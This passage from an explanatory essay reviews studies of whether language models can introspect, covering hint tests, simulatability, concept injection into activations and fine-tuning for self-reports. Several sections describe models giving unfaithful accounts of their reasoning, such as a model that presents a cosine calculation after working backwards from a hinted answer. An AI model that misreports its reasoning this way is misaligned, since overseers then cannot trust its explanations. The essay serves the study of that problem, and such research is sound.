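For the same reason, a switch in the answer shows only that the hint mattered, not how the network encoded the hint or used it. The copying and early-adding networks would respond identically to every change in their inputs. Barez and colleagues describe a case where Lindsey and colleagues learned more by using the same tracing method as for addition. They gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation that used 0.8 as the value of a cosine, and the tracing showed that it had chosen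 0.8 by working backwards from 4.

A model can acknowledge a hint without introspection, because the hint is in the prompt. A model that credited every hint it saw would have a perfect faithfulness rate even if it could not detect which ones had affected it. The faithfulness rate is only the numerator of the likelihood ratio. The denominator is how often the model credits a hint that made no difference, and researchers usually discard those cases. If a model credited 70 per cent of the hints that influenced it and 35 per cent of those that did not, the ratio would be 2, which is fairly weak evidence.

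### Predicting a model from its explanations

Hint tests only work on models that hints can mislead. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) expect such cases to become rarer as models improve. They quote the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic acknowledged that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Hints still mislead open-weight models, and those in Young's study adopted the wrong answer in 20 to 45 per cent of trials on average. But the expected decline is a good reason to want a test that does not depend on tricking the model.

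Mayne and colleagues instead measure how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has heart disease and gives his age as the main reason. An observer should then be better able to predict what the model will say about a similar but younger patient. The study used five other language models as observers. Each one predicted the model's answer to the second question twice, once knowing only its first answer and once knowing its explanation as well.

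The measure is called normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observers' accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, the explanations removed 30 per cent of the errors, so the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30 per cent. An NSG of 0 means the explanations did not help, and a negative value means they made the predictions worse.

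The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about matters such as health, income and moral dilemmas. The questions in a pair usually differed in only one or two details. Every model's explanations helped predict its answers, with NSGs from 11 to 37 per cent. The average NSG was highest for questions about predicting diabetes (42.8 per cent) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6 per cent). Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models do not always give the same answer twice, but most were avoidable. For Qwen3-32B, the NSG was 35.6 per cent, while perfect knowledge of its usual answers would have given 77.8 per cent.

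Between about 5 and 15 per cent of explanations misled all five observers. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it should not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

An explanation could help observers predict a model's behavior without drawing on anything inside the model. Most models probably treat age as a risk factor for heart disease, so any sensible explanation that mentions age will improve predictions. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from a different family.

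| Model family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |

The outsiders' explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of the predictive value comes from general knowledge of how such models answer. The remainder is small but consistent, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence of privileged access. The Gemma models also had an advantage, although they do not write a chain of thought, so models drawing on their own chains of thought probably doesn't fully explain it.

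Alternatively, a model that has learned to associate age strongly with heart disease may rely on age when it makes a prediction and also mention it whenever it discusses heart disease. Its explanations would then match its decisions better than an outsider's would, even if it had no access to the process behind a particular answer. People can do the same, as in the example of the person from Manhattan.

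### Asking what would change the answer

A model can also describe its decision rule by saying what would have changed its answer. If a clinician asks what would have to be different for a patient to count as low risk, the model might reply that it would have predicted low risk if the patient's blood pressure had been 110. Researchers can check this claim by giving the model the altered case in a new conversation, where its first answer cannot influence it.

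In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, could say what changes to an input would reverse their own predictions. In one task, the models used a person's age and education to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000. The researchers collected each model's answers for all 1,920 combinations, so they knew where its predictions changed. When they asked for any change that would reverse the prediction, the models' suggestions worked 97 per cent of the time on average. When they asked for the smallest such change, only 36 per cent worked.

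General knowledge is enough for the easier request. If a model has predicted a low income for a 65-year-old who left school after sixth grade, almost anyone could guess that it would predict a high one for a 35-year-old with a degree. In a similar task about house prices, o3 often just suggested the largest house available. Finding the smallest change requires knowing the point at which this particular model's prediction changes, and the models usually suggested changes too small to reach it.

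Random variation does not explain the failures. The researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91 per cent of the suggestions that failed did so every time. The models tested are from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. Among these models, neither greater general ability nor extra reasoning seemed to help.

### Reports that follow the wording

The previous tests concern reasons for an answer, but models also describe their current state, for example by saying they are frustrated or confident. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested whether such reports change when only the wording of the situation changes. Szeider asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to submit data to a system that rejected each attempt for a new reason. With each action, the model had to rate its distress from 1 ("at ease") to 7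 ("maximum distress").

In some runs, the models could also use a tool described as clearing "processing strain" and restoring a neutral state. It only returned a message that the reset was complete. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average, although none of the study's 200 runs succeeded at the task. A tool described only as checking the system's status had much less effect. Szeider then kept the soothing description but used a plainer message, and the ratings fell by 1.29 points, so the description alone was enough to lower them. In two of the four models, the effect persisted even when he told them to ignore such language and report only on their progress.

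The description told models to use the tool when they noticed strain, so they may have used it when their ratings were unusually high and likely to fall anyway. That could explain part of the drop, but not why ratings were also lower over the whole session than in runs with the status tool.

The ratings were therefore poor evidence of how the task was going. They could still have been accurate reports of an internal state, because the tool's description was part of the model's input and could have changed that state as well as the ratings. Szeider accepts both possibilities. To decide between them, researchers would need to know the model's internal state without relying on its ratings, for example by inserting a known state themselves.

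## Concepts planted in a model's activations

In October 2025, Jack Lindsey tested models' reports of their own thinking with a method he called concept injection. He put a known concept into a model's activations, asked the model whether it detected anything, and compared its answer with what he had planted. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes these experiments on nine Claude models, of which Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable.

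### How to plant a concept

To find the pattern of activations for a word such as "bread", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations just before it replied. He did the same with many other words and subtracted their average. The result, a concept vector, is a list of numbers that represents what is specific to bread. He could then add it to the model's activations at one layer while the model processed a different text:

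new activations = old activations + strength × concept vector

Suppose a layer's output were only two numbers. If "bread" gives (4, 1) and the other words average (1, 1), the concept vector is the difference, (3, 0). At a strength of 2, the researcher adds (6, 0) to the layer's output. This technique is called steering, because a strong enough vector makes a model talk about bread whatever the topic.

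In the main experiment, the prompt explained that a researcher would inject "thoughts" into the model's activations in some trials. It then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. The injection began just before this question and continued throughout the reply. A trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently, said it had detected a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

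This scoring follows from Lindsey's four criteria for introspective awareness: accuracy, grounding, internality and a representation of the state as such. He could check accuracy because he had chosen the concept, and grounding because he could change it. The rule about order supports internality because it excludes reports that the model could have inferred from its own words. He did not test the fourth criterion directly, but he had indirect evidence for it. Planting "bread" should make a model more likely to say "bread", but it has no obvious connection with saying "yes, I detect an injected thought".

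Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. They did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". In 100 control trials without an injection, none of the nine models claimed to detect one.

### What a "yes" is worth

Lindsey used the planted concept as the ground truth, as Weber's critics had used artificial pulses, and so could count hits and false alarms without trusting any report.

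We can estimate the likelihood ratio from these counts by dividing the hit rate, 0.20, by the false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate may be above zero even though 100 trials produced no false alarms. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing none in 100 trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.03. We can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than 3 per cent. The likelihood ratio is then at least 0.20 / 0.03, or about 7. Someone who began at even odds should be at least 87 per cent confident of an injection after a successful report.

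A denial is much weaker evidence than a report of an injection. The model failed to report about 80 per cent of the injections correctly, and it denied an injection in all the control trials. If we count every failure as a denial, a denial is about 0.8 times as likely with an injection as without one, which would lower a 50 per cent probability of an injection only to about 45 per cent.

The estimate of 7 is probably a little high, because Lindsey picked the layer and strength that worked best. It also depends on the prompt. When he asked Opus 4.1 only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of affirmative answers from 20 to 42 per cent, a ratio of about 2. Only 2 of those 50 replies suggested introspective awareness.

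Knowing which concept was planted also lets a researcher check only part of what a model writes. In one trial, Lindsey injected a pattern taken from text in capital letters. Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting, and added that it was "overly intense". Lindsey could compare the first claim with what he had planted, but he had no way to check the second. He warns that such details may be confabulated.

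### Making a model accept a word it did not choose

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with swapped photographs. Developers can write part of a model's reply for it, which is called prefilling. Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated answer such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident.

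He then added the vector for "bread" to the activations that came before the prefilled word. The model called the word an accident less often, and in some replies it said the word was intentional and made up a reason for thinking of bread. Adding the vector later, during the question about intention, did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier activations, not only on how well the word fitted the visible text.

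This is good evidence of grounding, but the report was false, because the researcher had written the word. A reader with only the transcript would have seen that "bread" did not fit and could have guessed correctly that it was an accident, so drawing on the internal state made the report less accurate in this case.

### Does injection simply make "yes" more likely?

An injection might make a model say "yes" to anything. To rule this out, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found that "yes" answers did not increase. *Introspection or entropy?*, a study of 14 openly available models, argues that this control can miss a real bias toward "yes".

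A model's choice between "yes" and "no" depends on the difference between two scores, called logits. If the score for "yes" is 10 lower than the score for "no", the probability of "yes" is about 0.005 per cent. Raising the "yes" score by 4 increases that probability to only 0.25 per cent, and a researcher who counts answers would probably never see the change. If the "yes" score started only 2 lower, the same rise would take the probability from 12 to 88 per cent. The answers to "Is the Earth flat?" could therefore look unaffected even if an injection moves their scores as much as it moves those for the detection question.

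When the study compared scores instead of answers, injections moved scores towards "yes" no more on the detection question than on factual questions, on average across the models. Individual models varied widely in both directions. Injections also tended to move scores towards "no" on questions such as "Is the Earth round?" The study concludes that an injection mostly weakens whatever preference the model already had.

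In another test, the study injected one concept and asked the model about either that concept or a very different one. For example, it injected "masquerades" and asked whether the model detected an injected thought about oceans. No model was significantly more likely to say "yes" when the concepts matched. The study suggests that models can still name the right concept in a free reply because the injected vector is still active as they write, which makes the word for that concept more likely.

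This is a serious objection to calling the answer introspection, but a weaker objection to using it as evidence. If an injection weakens a model's preference for "no", the model is still more likely to say "yes" after an injection than without one, but other things could weaken that preference too. This mechanism also can't explain a strong preference for "yes", because weakening a preference for "no" can at most make the two answers equally likely.

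### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested separately whether a model could detect that a concept had been injected and whether it could name the concept. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two very large open models. At the best layer for detection, 53.9 per cent of Qwen's coherent replies reported an injection. Qwen's rate of naming the right concept was at most 13.9 per cent at any layer. There were no false alarms in 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

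When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3 per cent. Similarly, a version of Opus 4 trained to refuse less sometimes claimed detections when Lindsey had injected nothing, and it most often named "apple" and "elephant". Qwen's other wrong guesses also tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the concepts Lederman and Mahowald had injected. If the models had partial access to the content, we would expect their wrong guesses to be related to the right answer, but they looked more like default words.

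Three further experiments support the idea that detecting an injection and naming it are separate processes:

- **A visible clue.** The researchers prefilled the concept word, such as "Bread", as the model's first reply. At one layer this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1 to 23.8 per cent. Detection never rose by more than 11.4 percentage points at any layer.
- **A shorter injection.** When they stopped the injection before the reply began, detection hardly changed, but with injections at later layers Qwen mentioned the concept much less often.
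- **The timing of guesses.** Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's replies. Correct ones came later, after about 43 words for one injection layer.

Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people may sense that something has happened and then work out a plausible story about it. A correct name is still evidence of what the researchers injected, because the model is much more likely to reply "volcanoes" after an injection of "volcanoes" than after one of "bread". But the injected vector may produce that word without the model having recognised anything.

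Their other controls show how easily injections produce false claims. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at a layer and strength where it distinguished the two, in 29 per cent of trials it said it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3 per cent of its coherent replies it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Claims about its own injected thoughts were more frequent than either, so a general tendency to agree does not explain all of them, though it probably explains some.

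### A strange prompt that passes for an injection

In Lindsey's main experiment, "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which only the second was true. They left the activations alone and began the prompt with a long demand that included lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi" and "Everything is about sushi". This makes the model's situation unusual, but anyone can see the cause by reading the prompt.

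When Gemma-3-27B had only two answers to choose from, it never claimed an injection in ordinary control trials. It claimed one in 10.9 per cent of trials with a real injection and in 48.5 per cent of trials with the strange prompt. A "yes" from Gemma is therefore strong evidence that the trial is not an ordinary one. But if the alternative to an injection is the strange prompt, a "yes" is evidence against an injection, with a likelihood ratio of 10.9 / 48.5, or about 0.22.

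Gemma had no way to say that someone had manipulated its prompt, so "yes" may have been the best answer available. Singh and colleagues therefore also ran the test with a choice of three answers. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-70B gave each answer under one wording of the question. Under another wording, its answers were close to chance.

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
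|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama claimed an injected thought in 40.2% of trials with an injected concept, 11.7% of ordinary trials and 17.3% of trials with a manipulated prompt. It made the claim 3.4 times as often after an injection as in an ordinary trial, and 2.3 times as often as after a manipulated prompt, so the claim carries some information about injections in particular. But Llama was poor at identifying the cause, because it blamed the prompt more often when the researchers had injected a concept than when they had manipulated the prompt.

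The ratio of 7 for Claude likewise compares injections only with ordinary trials. If Opus 4.1 claimed an injection in, say, 10 per cent of trials with a strange prompt, the ratio of injections to those trials would be 0.20 / 0.10 = 2. A person who wants to know whether somebody has altered a model's activations needs both ratios, because the first does not take strange prompts into account.

In the models' defense, every prompt changes the activations, so a demand to think about sushi might produce a state much like the one produced by injecting "sushi". A model could then report its state correctly but be wrong about where it came from. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine self-monitor might not know the origin of its states. But the demand was in the prompt, and the model could have used it to choose among the three answers.

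Singh and colleagues also set a stricter standard, which a model would not meet just by passing their test. They reserve introspection in the strong sense for second-order representation, meaning a representation about another representation. They compare this to a "reflective" computer program, which can obtain descriptions of the values in its memory and act on those descriptions, whereas an ordinary program only uses the values.

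Some researchers suggest looking for an internal signal that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing and that the model also uses for other purposes, such as expressing less confidence. Researchers should also check whether the signal only responds to a simpler cue. For example, a signal that seems to represent an injection might only respond to unusually large activations. They can test it on large activations without an injection, and on injections that leave the activations at their normal size.

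*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* rejects the contrast between introspection and detecting an anomaly, and counts any detection that meets its criteria as introspective access. The disagreement is partly about what the word "introspection" means. For using the reports as evidence, it matters more which alternative explanations a report can rule out.

### Detection that normal training hides

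The low hit rates may understate what the models' activations contain. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma3-27B before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They also removed its refusal direction, a pattern of activations that leads the model to decline requests, because they suspected that refusal training also teaches a model to deny having thoughts.

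| Version of Gemma3-27B | Claims after an injection | Claims without one | Ratio for a claim | Ratio for no claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before assistant training | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% | about 1 | about 1 |
| Released assistant | 10.8% | 0% | high, but uncertain | 0.89 |
| Refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 8.7 | 0.39 |

The first version claimed an injection about as often when there was none as when there was one, so hit rates alone mean little. Removing the refusal direction raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, but it also introduced false alarms, so it is not clear that a "yes" became better evidence. The absence of a claim did become better evidence that nothing had been injected. If the chance of an injection were 50 per cent beforehand, the absence of a claim would lower it to 47 per cent for the released assistant, but to 28 per cent for the version without the refusal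 direction.

Macar and colleagues also examined successive versions of another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B. It began to distinguish injections from controls only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, not after its earlier training to imitate good answers.

They then traced how Gemma arrives at "yes", using transcoders like those in the study of addition. "Gate" features late in the network promote the answer "no" by default. An injection activates many earlier features, which together suppress the gates and allow a "yes". When the researchers reset the most important gates to their values without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Copying the gates' values from trials with an injection into trials without one made Gemma claim a detection in up to 25.1 per cent of cases.

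The earlier features respond to changes in many directions, so it is unlikely that a few vectors just happen to resemble "yes". For some pairs of concepts, subtracting either vector from the other triggered a detection. A single direction that promoted "yes" could not explain this, because reversing it should promote "no". The circuit also fits Lederman and Mahowald's results, since naming the concept relied on largely different mechanisms in later layers. But a circuit that responds to many kinds of change might also respond to a strange prompt.

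Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a different prompt can also make a model more likely to report an injection. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first part of a fixed conversation, and stopped before asking about it, so any effect on the answer had to come from stored intermediate results. With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent. The injection therefore made "yes" about 50 times as likely with the document, compared with 1.5 times as likely without it.

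The researchers also used a technique called the logit lens to convert the activations at each layer into provisional answers. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100 per cent a few layers before the end and then dropped sharply. Lower confidence in "no" would not alone be expected to push "yes" that high. The network evidently held information about the injection that its final answer mostly left out.

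It is less clear that the document helped because the model understood it. A prompt that wrongly said the researchers had retrained the model's weights worked about as well, and the most accurate combination paired a vague question with meaningless filler text. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, worse than guessing. Injections shifted Qwen's answers to the detection question by up to 39.1 percentage points, but they also shifted its answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. Under some prompts, the answers to the confusing questions shifted more.

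Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked Qwen to choose the injected concept from a list of nine. With the best prompt, a late layer identified "programming" 99.9 per cent of the time and "death" 89 per cent of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". The model seems to have had access to the injected content, even though the injection had stopped before the question. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can leave traces that make the concept's word more likely without the model recognising them. The results show that the information survived, but not how the model used it.

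### Reporting where the change happened

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (September 2026) avoids yes-or-no questions. The researchers listed ten words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked the model for the label of the altered position. The text was the same whether or not a concept was injected. They scored only the first token of the answer so that the model could not pick up clues from its own reply.

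Gemma-3-12B chose the right position 66 per cent of the time, Qwen3-4B 54 per cent and LLaMA-3.1-8B 44 per cent, averaged over six ways of labelling the positions. Guessing among the ten would give 10 per cent. In trials with no planted concept, the models correctly answered "none" 88, 89 and 63 per cent of the time, respectively. The researchers had selected concepts that worked well in earlier trials, so arbitrary concepts would probably give lower rates.

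A general push towards "yes" cannot explain these answers, because it would not favour the right position. Gemma's answers are wrong in 34 per cent of trials. Even if all the wrong answers named a position, each of the nine wrong positions would be named in less than 4 per cent of trials on average. Gemma is therefore about 17 times as likely to report a particular position when the injection was there as when it was somewhere else.

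In one control, injecting random vectors of the same size did not work, so a disturbance of that size was not enough by itself. In another, a word in the list was replaced with the concept word, without an injection, and models did not reliably pick that position either. This is some evidence that they could tell a change in their activations from a change in the text, although one odd word in a list is a much milder disturbance than a page of instructions to be obsessed with sushi.

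The study found two groups of attention heads, the separate units of a model's attention component. About 32 "gate heads" in each model affect whether it reports any position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer help select which one. When the researchers redirected the router heads' attention to a different position, the models most often reported that position instead. Macar and colleagues also found a gate that controls reporting. This study is useful support for that finding because it examined the models' own components instead of a transcoder, though the two teams studied different tasks and the gates are different components.

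All these experiments plant something that models never encounter in training, as Lindsey acknowledges, so Weber's objection to artificial pulses applies to them too. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, from October 2026, comes closer to ordinary operation by studying preferences that models learned in training. It compared 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair made similar choices, but only one described its preferences accurately. The researchers measured which components mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, on a scale where 1 means identical. The researchers still needed the record of the models' choices to tell which reports were accurate.

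### Models that outsiders cannot test

Replications on open models have not settled what happens in Claude. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* applied Lindsey's strict scoring to a model of comparable scale and found no successes across many strengths and several layers. At high strengths, Llama reliably named the concept but wrote nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald found detection rates of up to 31.7 per cent in the same model, but they excluded incoherent replies and counted detections even when the model named the wrong concept. These choices may account for much of the difference.

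The paper reporting the failed replication discusses three interpretations of Lindsey's results: that introspection is common in large assistants, that it comes from Anthropic's training methods, or that only the most advanced Claude models have it. The failure is evidence against the first interpretation, at least under strict scoring, but does not rule out the other two.

In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reviewed a year of this research and reproduced its experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection in open models. He accepts that the most plausible candidates for real introspection are models that only their developers can examine, but thinks researchers with that access now have to show that their models are different.

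Lindsey's results give some reason to think they might be, since Opus 4 and 4.1 did better than the other Claude models he tested. But the trend across those other models was weak, and several open models have since passed a similar test but failed stricter ones. Shiller is right about where the burden lies. Outsiders can ask Claude whether it detects an injected thought, but they cannot inject one because they do not have its weights. Anthropic could run Singh and colleagues' third condition on Claude and publish the rates, or give an outside group enough access to do it.

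## Models trained to report on themselves

Most of the models in the injection experiments had not been trained to report on their activations. If this explains their mistakes, researchers could correct them by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. The examples would be questions about the model itself, paired with answers that researchers established without asking it.

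### Predicting their own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about replies they had not yet given. In a typical question, they asked a model what the second character of its output would be if it had to continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". The models had to answer without a chain of thought, and the researchers got the correct answer by giving the same model the phrase in a separate conversation.

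*Looking Inward* fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, then fine-tuned GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same number of questions about Llama's behaviour. If such examples were the only way to learn how Llama behaves, GPT-4o should have predicted Llama at least as well as Llama predicted itself. On tasks that neither model had practised, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent for GPT-4o. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour helped only slightly, and its accuracy levelled off at 35.2 per cent. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, with 49.4 per cent accuracy against 36.6 per cent. For the older GPT-3.5, the advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

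Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Where its answers had changed, its predictions of its own behaviour matched the new answers 35.4 per cent of the time and the old ones 21.7 per cent. If it had relied on memorised facts about its earlier behaviour, its predictions would have matched the old answers more often than the new ones.

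Binder and colleagues suggest that the models use self-simulation, in which the network works out "Fuji" as it normally would and later layers pick out the "u". This would give a model information that an outsider lacks, but only about what it would write, not about how it produces the answer. They acknowledge that anyone who wants to know what a model would write can run it.

The advantage disappeared on a question closer to the hint tests. The researchers trained models to predict whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" or challenged them in a similar way. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5 per cent accuracy, well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 per cent. Models also failed to predict features of long replies, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Self-simulation would explain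 this failure, because a network can't compose a whole story internally before writing its first word. The training also didn't consistently improve performance on broader tests of self-knowledge.

### Preferences chosen at random

A user who asks a model to explain itself usually wants to know why it gave an answer. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report this, using the method Morris and colleagues had used with people choosing rental homes. Unlike Morris and colleagues, they could first give their subjects new preferences.

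They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. "Macbeth", for example, was always buying a condo. Each kind of choice involved five attributes, and for each attribute the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100. The decision-maker takes the option with the higher score:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅

where wᵢ is the weight of an attribute and aᵢ is how much of it the option has. Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for ceiling height and +20 for floor area, and ignore the other three attributes. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.5 scores −72 + 10 = −62, while one with values of 0.2 and 0.4 scores −16 + 8 = −8. Macbeth therefore buys the smaller condo with the lower ceiling.

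The experiment then had four steps:

1. Fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without ever showing them the weights.
2. Have each model make 50 new choices as each decision-maker, and estimate from these the weights it is actually using.
3. In separate conversations, ask the model how heavily it weighs each attribute, without letting it state a choice.
4. Fine-tune the model on correct reports for half of the decision-maker characters, and repeat the third step for the other half.

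The second step confirmed that the models had largely learned the preferences. The weights they used correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. The table shows how well the models' reports matched the weights they used.

| Reports compared with actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses by the original model, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
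| After training in reporting as well | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences the models already had, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences the models already had, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row is an input-only baseline. The original models saw the same questions and could not guess the answers, because nothing about Macbeth or condos suggests a dislike of high ceilings. The trained models could not have inferred the weights from their own choices either, because those conversations contained no choices. Their reports are therefore much better evidence than a correct explanation of addition, which anyone could have given.

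The last two rows come from 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, for whom the researchers had instilled no preferences. They show that the training helped with more than the planted weights. But an outside model might also have used common sense to guess many of the preferences the model picked up from human writing. Some of the improvement may also come from learning how to use the scale.

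Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices might have separately taught a model to choose low ceilings when playing Macbeth and to describe Macbeth as someone who likes them. The model could then report the preference correctly by recalling a stored fact, without drawing on whatever drives its choices. Singh and colleagues raise the same possibility, though they say the study has strong controls against guessing from the input.

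An accurate stored fact is as good as introspection for someone who only wants to know the weights, but the difference matters once the model's choices change and the stored fact doesn't. Researchers could test for this by changing a model's choices, through further fine-tuning or an intervention on its activations, and checking whether its reports change too. Binder and colleagues ran a test of this kind with Claude's answers, but it concerned what the model would write rather than its reasons.

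### Self-knowledge or similarity

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) questions what a comparison between Llama and GPT-4o can show, because the two models differ in many ways. A model may predict itself best only because no other model is as similar to it. A near-identical model might predict Llama just as well without access to Llama's activations.

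They therefore compared 21 open models, including versions of OLMo-2 that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. For each pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they calculated how much more probable a model found the first:

preference = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

The researchers then asked each model which sentence was better English. If models can introspect on their knowledge of grammar, a model's answers should match its own preferences better than they match those of a nearly identical model. The answers matched the preferences of similar models somewhat better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched the model's own preferences no better than those of its near-identical counterpart. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and preferences never exceeded 0.25. The models had understood the question, since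 both their answers and their preferences usually favored the grammatical sentence. The result was the same on a simpler task, choosing the more likely next word.

Nobody had trained these models to report on themselves, so the study doesn't show that training would fail. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* does include such training, along with some closely related models. In the first task, explainer models described what kind of text activates a given feature of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers gave several models the feature's numbers in place of an ordinary word and fine-tuned them to reproduce descriptions from an automated interpretability method. They also tested the explainers on whole activations, which none of them had trained on.

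For features, another model scored how closely the descriptions agreed with the reference descriptions. For whole activations, the scores measure how well the descriptions predicted where the pattern would be active. Both sets of scores are out of 100.

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
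| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its assistant version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The predecessor did about as well as the model itself, so similarity explains the pattern better than privileged access, the paper's explanation. The researchers also find that an explainer does better when its activations resemble the target's. The larger Llama scored 33.8 on whole activations after they had trained a converter to align the two models' activations, but only 12.6 with a converter that started from random numbers.

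In the paper's other two tasks, the explainers predicted the effects of an experiment on Qwen3-8B. In one, the researchers replaced some of its activations, and in the other, they removed a hint such as "Hint: A" from an exam question.

| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B after training | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 54.1% | 58.1% |
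| Qwen3-8B without training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Before training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6 per cent of cases, although the researchers had chosen questions where removing it changed the answer about half the time. Training can therefore correct much of the error found in the hint tests, at least for one simple kind of hint. Qwen's advantage over Llama contrasts with Binder and colleagues' result for "Are you sure?", where the outside model did just as well. The comparison didn't include a model closely related to Qwen, so similarity could explain this advantage too.

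The accuracy of these explanations also depends on the methods that supplied the correct answers. This is not a problem for the removed hint, because the researchers ran the model again to get the answer. Descriptions of features are less reliable, since the automated method can mislabel a feature, and an explainer trained on its labels will learn any systematic mistakes. The paper recommends always checking such reports with more rigorous techniques when the stakes are high.

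### Answers that the text gives away

Training rewards a correct report however the model reached it. If the correct answer can be worked out from the visible text, a model may learn to read the text more carefully and never use its activations. Researchers therefore need to know whether a question can be answered from the text alone before they train a model on it.

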